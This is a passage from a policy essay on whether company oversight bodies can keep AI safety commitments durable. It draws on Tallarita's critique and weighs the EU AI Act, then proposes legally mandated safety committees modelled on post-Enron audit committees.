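Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School argued in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance*, published soon after Altman's reinstatement in 2023, that company governance cannot replace public regulation. Frazier (2026) interviewed him for *Anthropic’s Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* about what could make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit.

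There are good reasons to share his doubt. A company's founders write its rules, and a large enough coalition can usually rewrite them. People outside the company bear much of the risk but have little say. An oversight body also cannot stop a competitor from releasing a similar model. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as accepting this limit. The company is willing to embed evaluators, but will take the other steps in its plan for pacing AI development only if the whole industry does.

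The usual reply is that company oversight bodies have to suffice until regulation exists. The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission some power to restrict or withdraw dangerous models, but the United States has no comprehensive federal law on the most advanced models. A company's own overseers can see a model months before the public does, and they can stop an experiment even if it would not lead to a release. Even a strong regulator would depend heavily on people inside the company for information about unreleased models and internal experiments.

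This reply carries its own risk, because companies can cite their trusts and committees as a reason to delay legislation. But legislators can also require such bodies by law. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress required listed American companies to have audit committees of independent directors, and made those committees, rather than managers, responsible for hiring the outside auditor. A law on advanced AI could similarly require a safety committee, guarantee its access to test results and forbid the company to dismiss its members during a halt. Shareholders and founders could not then repeal those protections, even if they all agreed.
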